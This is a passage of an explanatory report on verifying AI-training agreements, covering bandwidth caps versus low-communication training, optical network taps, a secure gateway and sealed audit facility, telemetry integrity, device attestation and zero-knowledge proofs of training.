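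A DPU can limit only the traffic that passes through it. In the GB300 tray that NVIDIA's *Appendix B* specifies, the DPU handles storage and management traffic, while four separate network cards connect the tray's four GPUs to the compute fabric. To limit all of the tray's traffic, somebody would also have to disconnect or limit those four cards. The NVLink connections to the other trays also bypass the DPU, and if they stayed in place, the whole rack would still work as one fast unit.

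### Training that communicates less

All of this assumes that training has to exchange a full gradient at every step, but some methods don't need to. In low-communication training, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other groups. Researchers have an ordinary reason to develop these methods. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026), for example, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues try to reduce the waiting caused by communication in DiLoCo, the best-known method of this kind, to make large-scale training practical without the fast networks of a data centre.

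Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DiLoCo on the same two servers. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, but traffic rose to between 150 and 200 megabytes per second at each exchange. These bursts looked nothing like text inference and were at least 150 times the limit, so the alarm still caught the training easily.

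The report describes training progress as preserved but gives no figures for training speed or model quality, so it doesn't show how much an operator would lose by training this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a few small experiments on that question. A model with 150 million parameters learned about as well as with ordinary training. One with 1.1 billion did slightly worse, and worse still when its groups synchronised less often.

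Low-communication training is a bigger problem for a cap than for an alarm. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes take about 83 minutes to send. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, they would take 116 days, about 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours under the cap, about 20 times as long as the ordinary run's data takes without it. This comparison is crude because it assumes that sending data takes up most of the training time, but it suggests that the cap would be much less effective against low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard a hundredfold slowdown as prohibitive. An operator might accept a twentyfold slowdown on a small model, but probably not on a run that already takes months.

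The 2024 calculation builds in a margin for such methods. It assumes that groups exchange data a hundred times less often and that compression makes each exchange a hundred times smaller. Together, these assumptions reduce the training traffic for each group from 131 gigabytes per second to

131 gigabytes / (100 × 100) ≈ 13.1 megabytes per second

This is still about 100 times the proposed cap, so training would take about 100 times as long. But the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic falls from 1.5 million to about 150. Another hundredfold reduction would bring it to about 1.5.

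The margin is uncertain in both directions. The evidence for compression came from fine-tuning, where compression may be easier than in training from scratch, and multiplying the two savings assumes that they don't interfere with each other. Operators could also divide a model's layers between groups and send intermediate results instead of gradients. Even if they compressed those results a hundredfold, the cap in the example would limit the run to about 1/2,000 of Llama's training speed.

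Researchers disagree about how long training will continue to require more communication than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this an assumption that is true at present, and O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to become a larger challenge. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a more sceptical essay, argues that the gap need not always exist. Inference text can also be compressed. According to the 2024 report's forecast, tokens could shrink from 17 bits to less than one, which would let inference run on about 5 kilobytes per second in the worked example and allow a much tighter cap. That wouldn't help with images, and the experiment's image traffic was already close to its limit.

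The disagreement is mostly about future methods, which nobody can measure. For a verifier, this means a cap needs regular revision. A cap designed for the methods of 2024 might do little against those of 2028, and a permanent limit built into the chips would be much harder to correct than a cap.

### How closely four GPUs resemble a cluster

The experiment is a useful first test, but it was very small. It also isn't an independent check on Aaron Scher's proposal, because Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 report, supervised the experiment.

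The servers had no fast links between GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs in a server at about 32 gigabytes per second, compared with around 600 in a typical A100 training server. The 72 GPUs in a modern rack share 130 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, and far more of a job's traffic stays inside the rack. A verifier therefore can't predict the traffic crossing the compute fabric just by multiplying the measured rates by the number of GPUs.

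With fast racks, some training could also take place inside the boundary, where a cap has no effect. This would be too slow for the largest models. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 19 years to do the work of Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run, and newer chips would be several times faster but would still take years. However, a cap between groups wouldn't prevent the training of smaller models or further training of an existing one.

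The inference tests were even less representative. The text model fit on one server, so the link between the two servers didn't have to carry traffic within a copy of the model. Commercial systems often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in many servers. Some also process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, which requires moving large amounts of intermediate data between them. An operator could keep all this traffic inside one capped group only if the group were large enough, and a larger group can also do more training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this trade-off.

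The experiments also left out scientific computing and the many short experiments that AI companies run. A weather simulation may need constant exchanges between servers, so it could be mistaken for training. Training methods that adjust only a small part of a model send smaller gradients, so they could go undetected. Reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, also remains untested.

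The weakest part of the set-up is its reliance on the operator for the readings. Under the proposed procedure, the verifier supplies the monitoring program, but the operator installs it on its own servers and has to vouch that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the figures. The prototype could not support either assurance. It read only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, not the other network cards or the management network, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an average developer could falsify its reports without much effort.

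The paper suggests attestation as a stronger option, but it was not built. Engineers could install the monitor in its present form in a couple of person-weeks without buying any equipment, so it suits a company that wants to start reporting voluntarily. A rival government would need a device that measures or limits the link without relying on the operator's servers.

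## Designs for network taps that the operator does not control

Most of the longer links in a cluster are optical fibres, and a passive glass splitter can copy the light they carry. The splitter consists of two fibres fused together for a short stretch, so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. The original fibre continues to its usual receiver, and the new one leads to a second receiver that belongs to the verifier. The splitter has no chip, software or power supply. Cankaya points out that two governments that distrust each other's electronics can still both inspect the glass under a microscope.

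### What a tap costs in light and time

Dividing the light leaves less for the original receiver. Engineers measure the loss in decibels. If a fraction *f* of the light stays on its original path, the loss is

−10 × log₁₀(*f*)

An even split loses 3 decibels in theory, and the Fiber Optic Association's guide *Optical splitter* gives 3.6 as typical. The standard for one common kind of 400-gigabit link allows a total loss of about 3 decibels between transmitter and receiver, so an even split would break the link.

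Uneven splits are more promising. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, considers splitters that divert only 5 or 10% of the light. Diverting 10% costs 0.46 decibels, plus up to 0.3 for imperfections and joins. On a link with 100 metres of fibre and four connectors at 0.35 decibels each, the total is

(4 × 0.35) + 0.04 + 0.76 = 2.2 decibels

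That leaves only about 0.8 decibels to spare. Corning, which sells tap modules and has tested 400-gigabit transceivers with them, warns that every further connector in a real building can add 0.25 to 0.6 decibels of loss. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that the amount of light reaching the receivers varies widely. Even half a decibel of extra loss would make some of the weakest links fail.

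The verifier's receiver gets only the tenth of the light that the tap diverts. At the signalling rate of common 400-gigabit links, the best simple receiver that Cankaya found would get between 0.3 decibels less light than it needs and 2.7 decibels more, depending on the laser. At twice that rate, which upcoming 1.6-terabit links use, it would be 2 to 5 decibels short. Amplifiers or more sensitive detectors might make up the shortfall, but they would cost more. Some short links use fibre with a wider core, which works with cheaper lasers. Cankaya doesn't expect passive taps to work on those links without new transceivers.

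Instead of an optical tap, a verifier could use a mirror port, a spare port to which a switch sends copies of the packets on another port. This needs no new hardware and takes no light from the link. But the operator controls what the switch copies, so the verifier has to trust the operator. Mirror ports also often leave out damaged packets, according to *PacketRaven Network TAP*, a product page from NEOX Networks, which sells taps.

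The third method is an active device in the line, which turns the light into electrical signals, reads them and sends them on as new light. Unlike a splitter, it can also change or delay packets, which is useful for some purposes. But the operator depends on the verifier's device to pass everything on correctly, and the link goes down if the device fails.

| Method | Who has to trust whom | Light lost | Delay |
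|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter | Neither side has to trust the other's electronics to make the copy | 0.5 to 0.8 decibels | Practically none |
| Mirror port | The verifier trusts the operator's switch | None | None for the original packets |
| Active device | The operator relies on the device not to alter or lose traffic | None, because it sends fresh light | Tens of nanoseconds, or more by design |

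The delay figure in the last row comes from financial trading, where speed matters. Arista, a maker of network equipment, advertises delays of 5 nanoseconds for copying a data feed to several receivers and 45 nanoseconds for merging several feeds into one.

### One request through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) combines splitters with an active device called the Secure Gateway Device. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through this device, and the verifier receives only hashes of that traffic. Cankaya's later system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds the procedure for auditing those hashes.

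Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question and the answer is 120 tokens long. The question arrives at the data centre encrypted. A server at the entrance decrypts it and sends it through the gateway to the accelerators. The answer comes back the same way, in the worst case as 120 packets, each containing one token and about 200 bytes of formatting. The gateway processes these packets along with file transfers, staff log-ins and other users' conversations, without distinguishing between them.

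Before forwarding a packet, the gateway standardises its timing and overwrites the header fields that a sender could fill in freely. Some of those fields must be unpredictable for security reasons, so the gateway needs random values that neither side has chosen. The two sides produce them with an electronic coin flip. Each sends the other a hash commitment to a string of bits, then both reveal their strings. The gateway writes a 1 where the strings differ and a 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

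The gateway then computes one hash for each group of packets. In the paper's example, a group has 150 packets, so the first hash covers the whole 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the next user's answer. The group size is a compromise between privacy and the work needed to check a hash. A single packet containing one token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all to find out what the user had read. One hash for a whole month would reveal nothing, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

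The verifier's device sends the hashes out on their own fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the operator an identical copy. The operator has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The hashes also pass through a relay that the operator controls, which resends them on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. Because the operator could alter the hashes in the relay, a second splitter after it lets the verifier's device check that they came out unchanged. Both sides record when the hashes arrive.

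Nothing more happens to the conversation unless the verifier asks about it. Until then, the verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the traffic itself, together with a list of which requests and answers belong to which hash. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the year's traffic at

2 × 10⁸ tokens × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes

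Storing the data would take about €22.5 million of disks, at €500 per 28-terabyte disk. Most of the volume is repetitive formatting, so compression could greatly reduce it. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes a year with one hash per packet. Storing one per 150 packets would reduce that to about 1.3 petabytes.

Months later, the verifier picks the hash of our conversation at random. In the audit described in the system overview, the challenge would go over a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the operator's data centre. The facility has three small computer clusters from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. The operator supplies the stored packets and details of how it ran the model, including the weights, the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing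 at once.

Each cluster hashes the packets and compares the result with the hash from the gateway. It then runs the declared model on the user's question to check whether the model produces the same 120 tokens, and checks whether this use of the model followed the rules. If every check passes on all three clusters, the facility releases only the hash that the verifier asked about. If the clusters find a violation, the facility can release the hashes of the suspicious data. Nobody outside the facility reads the conversation in either case.

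An audit can also end early. If the operator can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If the model gives a different answer, the operator may have described the job falsely or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the three clusters produce different results, the facility releases nothing and the two sides investigate that too.

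Getting exactly the same answer is difficult because accelerators round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally changes the next token. The number of requests processed together can affect that order, so the operator has to record it. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters, but describes it as an unoptimised proof of concept.

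A successful audit shows that the declared model gives the recorded answer to the recorded question. It provides only indirect evidence about what else the cluster was doing. If audited work accounts for nearly all of the cluster's capacity, little is left for hidden work, and the results of any hidden work would still have to leave through the gateway. That argument depends on the gateway being the only way out, which guards, inspections and sensors have to ensure. Cankaya and colleagues also report a residual leak through the gateway that they cannot yet stop.

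### How many records to check

The verifier can't recompute everything, and doesn't need to. As with gaps in a server's memory, if a fraction *p* of the records are false, *k* random checks have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of catching at least one. With one record in a thousand false and 3,200 challenges, that is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a cluster that produces a trillion records a year needs no more challenges than one that produces a million. When the fraction of false records, *p*, is small, it takes about 3/*p* challenges to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, so if *p* falls by a factor of ten, ten times as many challenges are needed.

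| False records | Challenges for a 95% chance | Equivalent share of 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 GPUs |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 GPUs |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10 GPUs |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1 GPU |

The last column assumes that every record represents the same amount of computing. On that assumption, there is little reason to go beyond the second or third row, since ten GPUs can't train a large model in any reasonable time.

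The recomputation itself takes little compute. In the paper's example, 3,200 challenges cover 480,000 tokens, which one GPU could generate in four minutes at the speed assumed above. Exact recomputation is slower, and the facility also has to process the questions and the earlier parts of long answers. Still, Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three racks.

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem. If one record in 10,000 failed because of a corrupted disk or a software bug, a verifier making 3,200 challenges would have a 27% chance of finding at least one bad record in a cluster where nobody had cheated. In the overview, Cankaya calls for tests to establish how often such failures occur, followed by an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a violation. Neither exists yet. The formula also assumes that the gateway hashed the traffic, so sampling the records can't reveal work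 that was never recorded.

The overview's second plan needs no sealed facility. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove it ran a calculation correctly without showing the data. These proofs are slow to produce. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly, so the facility is the more realistic plan for now.

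### Where to put the taps

The example so far has been inference. Training sends very little through the front-end network while it runs, so a verifier interested in training must also consider the other networks. Cankaya's research note compares the options for a unit of 256 GPUs.

| Network | Traffic per 256 GPUs | What the tap would capture | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
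| Front-end | Under 1 gigabit per second | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | About 1.5 terabits per second on average, 25.6 at most | Hashes of everything | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Compute fabric | Up to about 205 terabits per second | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5% |

The front-end figure assumes that the unit produces 385,000 tokens per second at 250 bytes each. It is a minimum because it counts only answers to users, and Cankaya had no data on what else crosses a real data centre's boundary. But even a hundred times as much traffic would be manageable. An active device would also have time to work, since the gateway might hold packets for 10 milliseconds and a user typically waits 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token.

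A front-end tap records the instructions that start a training run and anything that comes out of it. If the operator later offers the new model to users, audits can show that an undeclared model is producing the answers. A run whose results stay in the building might leave hardly any trace in the tap's records. These records can support a claim about which models are in use, but they are weak evidence that no training took place.

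Storage traffic is more informative about training, because a run has to read its data and save checkpoints. A tap on the storage network could show that the cluster loaded an undeclared model or dataset, and auditors could open a challenged checkpoint in the sealed facility to see whether it belongs to a declared run. The traffic comes in bursts: in records from the AI company DeepSeek that Cankaya cites, it peaked at about 40 gigabytes per second but averaged only 3. Several units can therefore share hashing equipment if they don't all peak at once. A storage tap wouldn't reveal extra, undeclared use of a model the operator had already declared.

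Only the compute fabric carries the gradient exchange, the most direct evidence of large-scale training. But it carries more than 200,000 times as much traffic as the front-end network, far too much to store, and any added delay would slow the training. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link that leaves the unit and connecting all the splitters to an optical switch, which passes on the light from one randomly chosen link at a time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would still produce about 20 gigabits per second, but one programmable chip could process that.

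A captured fragment is a long list of numbers that an auditor cannot interpret without context, so the operator would label each transfer with its job, training step and model layer. The auditor could then rerun a small part of the declared training from a saved checkpoint and check whether the same numbers appear. Because a gradient depends on the model and the text it has just processed, a match is strong evidence that the declared step took place.

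The sampling formula can estimate how quickly this might find an undeclared run. If the run uses 1% of the links and transmits a fifth of the time, a random look at one link has a 0.2% chance of catching it transmitting, and about 1,500 looks give a 95% chance. At one look per second, that takes 25 minutes. This is optimistic, because somebody also has to check each fragment against the declared work, and 1,500 partial reruns would take much longer than 25 minutes.

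Splitters work only on optical links, and the fast links inside a modern rack are copper. To copy a copper signal, either a device has to rebuild it electronically, which adds about 60 nanoseconds at every hop with current parts, or the maker of the switch chip has to build in a copying function. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Google's newest clusters are optical inside but hard to tap for other reasons, and each can hold more than 9,000 chips. According to the research note, a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap on its outer links.

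Encryption may also make captured traffic hard to audit. If the operator holds the keys, it can save them and hand them over during an audit. But NVIDIA is moving towards encrypted links whose keys even the operator can't read, and an auditor could do little with traffic captured from those links.

### Prices and supplies

Cankaya's overview aims for a total cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The research note is slightly stricter and sets the upper limit at 5%. By either standard, front-end taps are remarkably cheap. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya multiplies the estimated traffic by 100 to be safe and arrives at about 300 transceivers and 150 programmable chips:

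(300 × $450) + (150 × $5,000) = $885,000

The taps would cost roughly 0.01% as much as the data centre used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. This covers only materials, not guards, inspections, installation or the sealed facility, and nobody has published an estimate for the whole system. The operator's disks would cost far more than the taps. At the rate estimated earlier, disks for 200,000 GPUs would cost about €45 million a year, unless the operator compressed the data.

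The other figures are less certain. In one appendix to the research note, storage taps add up to 0.6 to 0.75% of the cost of a unit, compared with 0.3 to 0.5% in the main text. The difference is roughly the cost of replacing transceivers that don't work with splitters. For the compute fabric, the lower figure is 0.2% ($25,000 for a $12 million unit), and much of the range above it comes from the cost of replacing transceivers.

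For a worldwide agreement, the supply of optical switches could matter more than price. Cankaya considers a future stock of computing power equal to 100 million H100 GPUs. With one optical switch for every 256 GPUs, the compute fabric taps would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. One forecast for 2029 was just over 50,000, though a more recent forecast is higher. The research note therefore suggests starting with front-end taps, adding storage taps within about a year and installing compute fabric taps over several years.

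### What already exists

Stock exchanges have used similar equipment for years. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, installed 60 devices that copy every packet entering or leaving its trading network and record the time to the nearest nanosecond. Markets Media's *Deutsche Börse Taps Metamako for Trade Monitoring* (2018) reported the installation. Arista, which now sells the devices, says they capture bursts of traffic without losing packets.

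The example is encouraging for the technology, but the links in Frankfurt run at 10 gigabits per second, one-fortieth the speed of a 400-gigabit link. The exchange also owns the taps and uses them to monitor its own customers, so its position is closer to a cloud provider's than to a foreign inspector's.

Telephone and internet companies also copy traffic for the police when the law requires it. According to Cankaya's overview, about 100 service providers use passive probes from one American supplier, Subsentio. The sealed facility has precedents in nuclear arms control, where researchers have built systems that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

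Many of the gateway's components exist separately. Companies sell passive taps for links of up to 400 gigabits per second. Researchers have shown that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its circuits, although Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does this. A group at Rice University turned a programmable switch into a device that cleans up packet headers and timing, but the design assumes that everyone trusts the switch.

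Nobody has assembled the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs testing on real hardware. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of what a single 100-gigabit link carries. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months and to need little more than one inference server, one gateway and one audit server. Such a test would show whether the hashes match and how often honest records fail, but not how well the system would resist an operator with a state's resources.

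Taps on the storage network and compute fabric also depend on optical splitters, and it is not yet known whether these work reliably at current signalling rates in a real data centre, with its dust, ageing lasers and extra connectors. Amodo Design, the company behind the memory-wiping experiments, is investigating this. If splitters prove unreliable, the verifier will have to rely mostly on the front-end network, where an active device can serve as the tap but training is hardest to detect.

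## Whether the readings can be trusted

A splitter in a fibre gives the verifier its own copy of the traffic. Most other readings, such as the count of bytes sent by a switch port, reach the verifier through equipment that the operator runs, and they can change or disappear at any stage along the way.

### From the port to the verifier

Take the 800-gigabit port described earlier, which transmits at full speed for a fifth of every second. In ten seconds it sends 200 gigabytes.

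A circuit in the switch chip adds the length of each packet to a running total. The chip's designer decides what counts as length, such as whether to include the 20 bytes of spacing and timing signals that Ethernet puts around each packet. Including them raises the total by 0.5% for 4,096-byte packets but by 31% for 64-byte ones. Only the designer or the factory can change the circuit. Sending a known amount of traffic through the port would reveal a constant error, but not one that occurs only under untested conditions.

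Firmware, the low-level software that the switch maker supplies, then reads the total. It can undercount by accident, because a 32-bit total returns to zero every 43 milliseconds at full speed, and firmware that misses a reset leaves out 4.3 gigabytes. Anyone who can install new firmware can also change what it reports, so a verifier would want to know which version is running.

The switch's operating system attaches the port's name and the time to each reading. The operator's administrators can rename the port, reset the total or turn off reporting. A reset shows up as a sudden drop to zero, but so does a power cut. Clock errors are harder to notice. If two readings are really 11 seconds apart but their timestamps are 10 seconds apart, the calculated rate is 10% too high.

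A verifier can check all of these stages against the port at the other end of the cable, which should have received about 200 gigabytes in the same ten seconds, apart from damaged packets. An operator that runs both switches could alter both totals, so a match is much stronger evidence when the verifier or a cloud provider controls one end.

The reading next crosses the management network to a collector. Messages can get lost, but if the switch numbers them, the collector can detect the gap. Switches typically encrypt this connection instead of signing each reading, so readings are protected only until they reach the collector. The collector's software converts the units and stores the result in a database. To save space, the database may later replace old readings with hourly averages, which erases the bursts even if nobody meant to hide them. Database administrators can also edit or delete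 entries, though a hash commitment made when the reading arrived would expose the change.

Finally, someone at the operator exports the data and chooses which ports and dates to include. Data is easiest to leave out at this stage, and the verifier may not notice unless the two sides have already agreed on a list of ports and reporting times.

A signature protects a reading only against changes made after a device signs it. If the switch signs the total, the verifier can detect any later change. If the operator signs the finished report, the verifier can confirm who sent it but can't tell whether the data was changed at an earlier stage.

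### Authentic, accurate and complete

A reading is authentic if it comes from the named device and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if it is close to the true value. A set of readings is complete if it covers every port and every period that it should. Each of these can fail while the other two hold:

| Case | Authentic | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch signs a total that a firmware bug has made 4.3 gigabytes too low | Yes | No | Yes |
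| After a crash, an administrator types the correct total into the database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signed and correct readings cover 63 of a switch's 64 ports | Yes | Yes | No |

Cryptography mostly helps with authenticity. Checking accuracy requires a known test signal or a second instrument. Completeness is the hardest to establish, because the readings that the verifier receives may all be good even if others are missing.

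Comparing the total traffic into and out of a switch's reported ports is a partial test for a missing port. Whatever enters a switch should leave it, apart from packets the switch discards. If the 63 reported ports received 200 gigabytes more than they sent, the missing port probably sent the difference. But in a ring AllReduce, each participant sends as much as it receives. If the missing port carried 200 gigabytes each way, the totals for the other 63 would still balance and the test would miss it. The verifier would then have to look at the switch and follow its cables.

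### Protecting telemetry inside packets

In-band telemetry is especially exposed because each switch writes its readings into a packet that later switches can change. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) format described earlier has no protection against this. *Integrity Protection of In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Data Fields* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such changes, but not to prevent them.

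Suppose a packet crosses switches A, B and C, each of which has its own secret key.

1. Switch A adds its readings and a number that it never uses twice. From these and its key, it computes a 16-byte check value.
2. Switch B adds its own readings. It computes a new check value from them, the old check value, A's number and its own key, and the new value replaces the old one.
3. Switch C does the same.
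4. A computer called the validator, which has all three keys, repeats the calculations in order and compares the result with the check value in the packet.

If someone changes B's queue reading from 1.4 megabytes to 0.1 after the packet has left B, the two results will differ. The single-use number exposes old readings attached to a new packet. Carrying only one check value saves space, but a mismatch then doesn't show which reading changed. The protection adds 32 bytes, so the telemetry in the earlier three-switch example grows from 56 bytes to 88, or 2.1% of a 4,096-byte packet.

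The method covers only a small part of a reading's path. Switch B can still report false readings of its own. The validator can't detect when someone has removed the entire telemetry header or delayed a packet to make the network look congested. Brockners and colleagues also exclude the reports that switches send directly to the monitoring system, and anything that happens to the data after the validator checks it.

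Shared secret keys cause a further problem between parties that distrust each other. Anyone who holds all the keys can forge readings as well as check them. If the operator runs the validator, its results are no more independent than the operator's own claims. If the verifier runs it, the verifier could invent an incriminating reading and the operator would have no way to prove it false. The proposal assumes that one organisation manages every device, so this problem doesn't arise there. Digital signatures would solve it, but they take longer to compute and use more space, which is a drawback for a switch that forwards millions of packets per second.

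The IETF hasn't yet adopted the proposal as a standard. Brockners and colleagues had submitted it to the IETF's steering group by March 2026, and the July version was still a draft.

### What attestation covers

Guidance on attesting switches and routers is more mature. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how to check a device that contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs data with keys it never releases.

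A switch starts up in stages, and each program hashes the next one before running it. The TPM records the hashes in a register that nobody can set directly:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value therefore depends on every program loaded and the order in which they were loaded. When the verifier requests it, the TPM signs the register's value, and the switch supplies a log of what it loaded. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log, then compares each entry with a list of approved hashes, usually from the manufacturer. The log can include security settings as well as programs.

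A switch that started in March can prove in October what software it loaded at startup, but not what has happened in its memory since. The log can also cover programs that start later, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running software to future work. Their procedure also doesn't attest a device's location or connections. Even a genuine switch with approved software could have an undeclared cable or an inaccurate byte counter.

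Some of the procedure's assumptions don't suit a suspicious verifier. The first program a device runs can't be checked by an earlier one, so the verifier has to trust whoever supplied it. The procedure also assumes that the device's owner will protect it physically, because a counterfeit containing a stolen TPM might be impossible to tell from the original. In a cluster, the owner is the operator, whose claims the verifier is checking, so the verifier would need its own seals, guards or inspections. A foreign government might also be wary of guidance written by employees of Juniper, Cisco and the US National Security Agency.

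Some recent accelerators support attestation too. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, for example, can sign a report on their firmware and security settings. Such a report could help show that approved firmware produced the power and utilisation readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, but it wouldn't show whether the GPU was training a model or mining cryptocurrency.

### The dispute over trusted chips

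One way to shorten the path is to build the monitoring into the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could report how much computing a training run used, what data and techniques it involved, and which other chips took part. They consider parts such as secure meters and counters that can only go up. A chip could sign these totals before the operator's software touched them, without revealing the model. Someone would still have to design and manufacture these chips and replace the ones already in use. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge long lead times and list protection against physical tampering by states as an unsolved problem.

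Cankaya thinks rival states should stop looking for a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the visible layout unchanged, so the sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

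This evidence shows that a state could hide a flaw in an accelerator, but not that any accelerator has one. That possibility may matter very little to a domestic regulator that already trusts the manufacturer, but for a government that must rely on a rival's chips, even a small chance of a hidden flaw could undermine every reading. O'Gara and colleagues see it as an advantage that a few firms, mostly in countries allied with the United States, control the chip supply, but a rival of the United States would see this as a reason for distrust.

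In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own device, and the two sides compare results. The gateway and the sealed audit facility use the same principle. The trusted device can be very simple. Suppose the verifier wants to rerun part of a declared training job but has only a commercial GPU, which it doesn't trust. A small device that it does trust sends the GPU the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, then compares that result with the GPU's answer. A compromised GPU can't copy the claimed result because it never received it.

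The small device could be simple enough for experts to check completely. Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research system in which a separate device checks a processor's calculations before any results can leave. The checking device in the prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Comparison is much less useful if the devices share a weakness. Suppose the verifier's device and a third party's device each have a 5% chance of being secretly compromised. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is

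0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

But if both devices use the same communication chip, and that chip has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that defeats them both, the combined risk rises to about 2.2%. Buying more devices with the same chip would never bring the risk below 2%.

Under Cankaya's rules, a country should distrust any chip that it didn't make and assemble itself, even after an inspection. Few countries can make advanced chips, but older manufacturing methods might be enough for simple devices. The design also depends on guards and inspections, so a country has to rely partly on the people watching the building, not on the chip alone.

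A third option is zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya suggests could replace the sealed audit facility. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to apply them to training without most of the computation they usually require. Before training, the operator commits to the model's design, its starting parameters and its data. During training, the GPUs publish hashes of selected intermediate results, and a tap hashes the traffic between servers.

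An auditor later picks a training step. The operator reruns it from saved parameters and produces a proof that the results match both sets of hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct. The proof software would handle the GPU's own rounding, which existing systems can't. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, keeping the parameters from the last 100 steps would take

100 × 810 gigabytes = 81 terabytes

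which is modest for a large cluster.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training was about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Most of the 2 to 10% comes from making the GPUs round their results identically every time, which slowed a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s. The estimate doesn't apply to every large run, because tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic within each layer, currently loses 64 to 89% of its communication bandwidth when rounding must be identical. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) or traffic inside a server.

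The proof still depends on a trustworthy instrument, because an operator that supplied every hash could invent a consistent record of training that never happened. The design needs either a tap that the auditor owns or a network card that can attest to its software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer the tap because the card is more vulnerable to a compromised supply chain, but they would accept the card at first because it works with existing clusters.

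| Approach | What the verifier still has to trust | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring built into chips | The chip's design, factory and protection against tampering | 6 to 10 years, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Comparing separate devices | Its own simple device, and the guards and inspections | Weeks or months to install, as Cankaya's goal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The tap or network card, and the proof software | About 3 years to a proof of concept, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

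These times aren't directly comparable. The first is an estimate for a finished system by supporters of a rival approach, the second is a goal for equipment that nobody has yet assembled, and the third runs only to a demonstration, with 13 listed problems to solve on the way. The approaches can also work together, since Cankaya's design and the zero-knowledge design can both begin with the same tap.

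### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot teach

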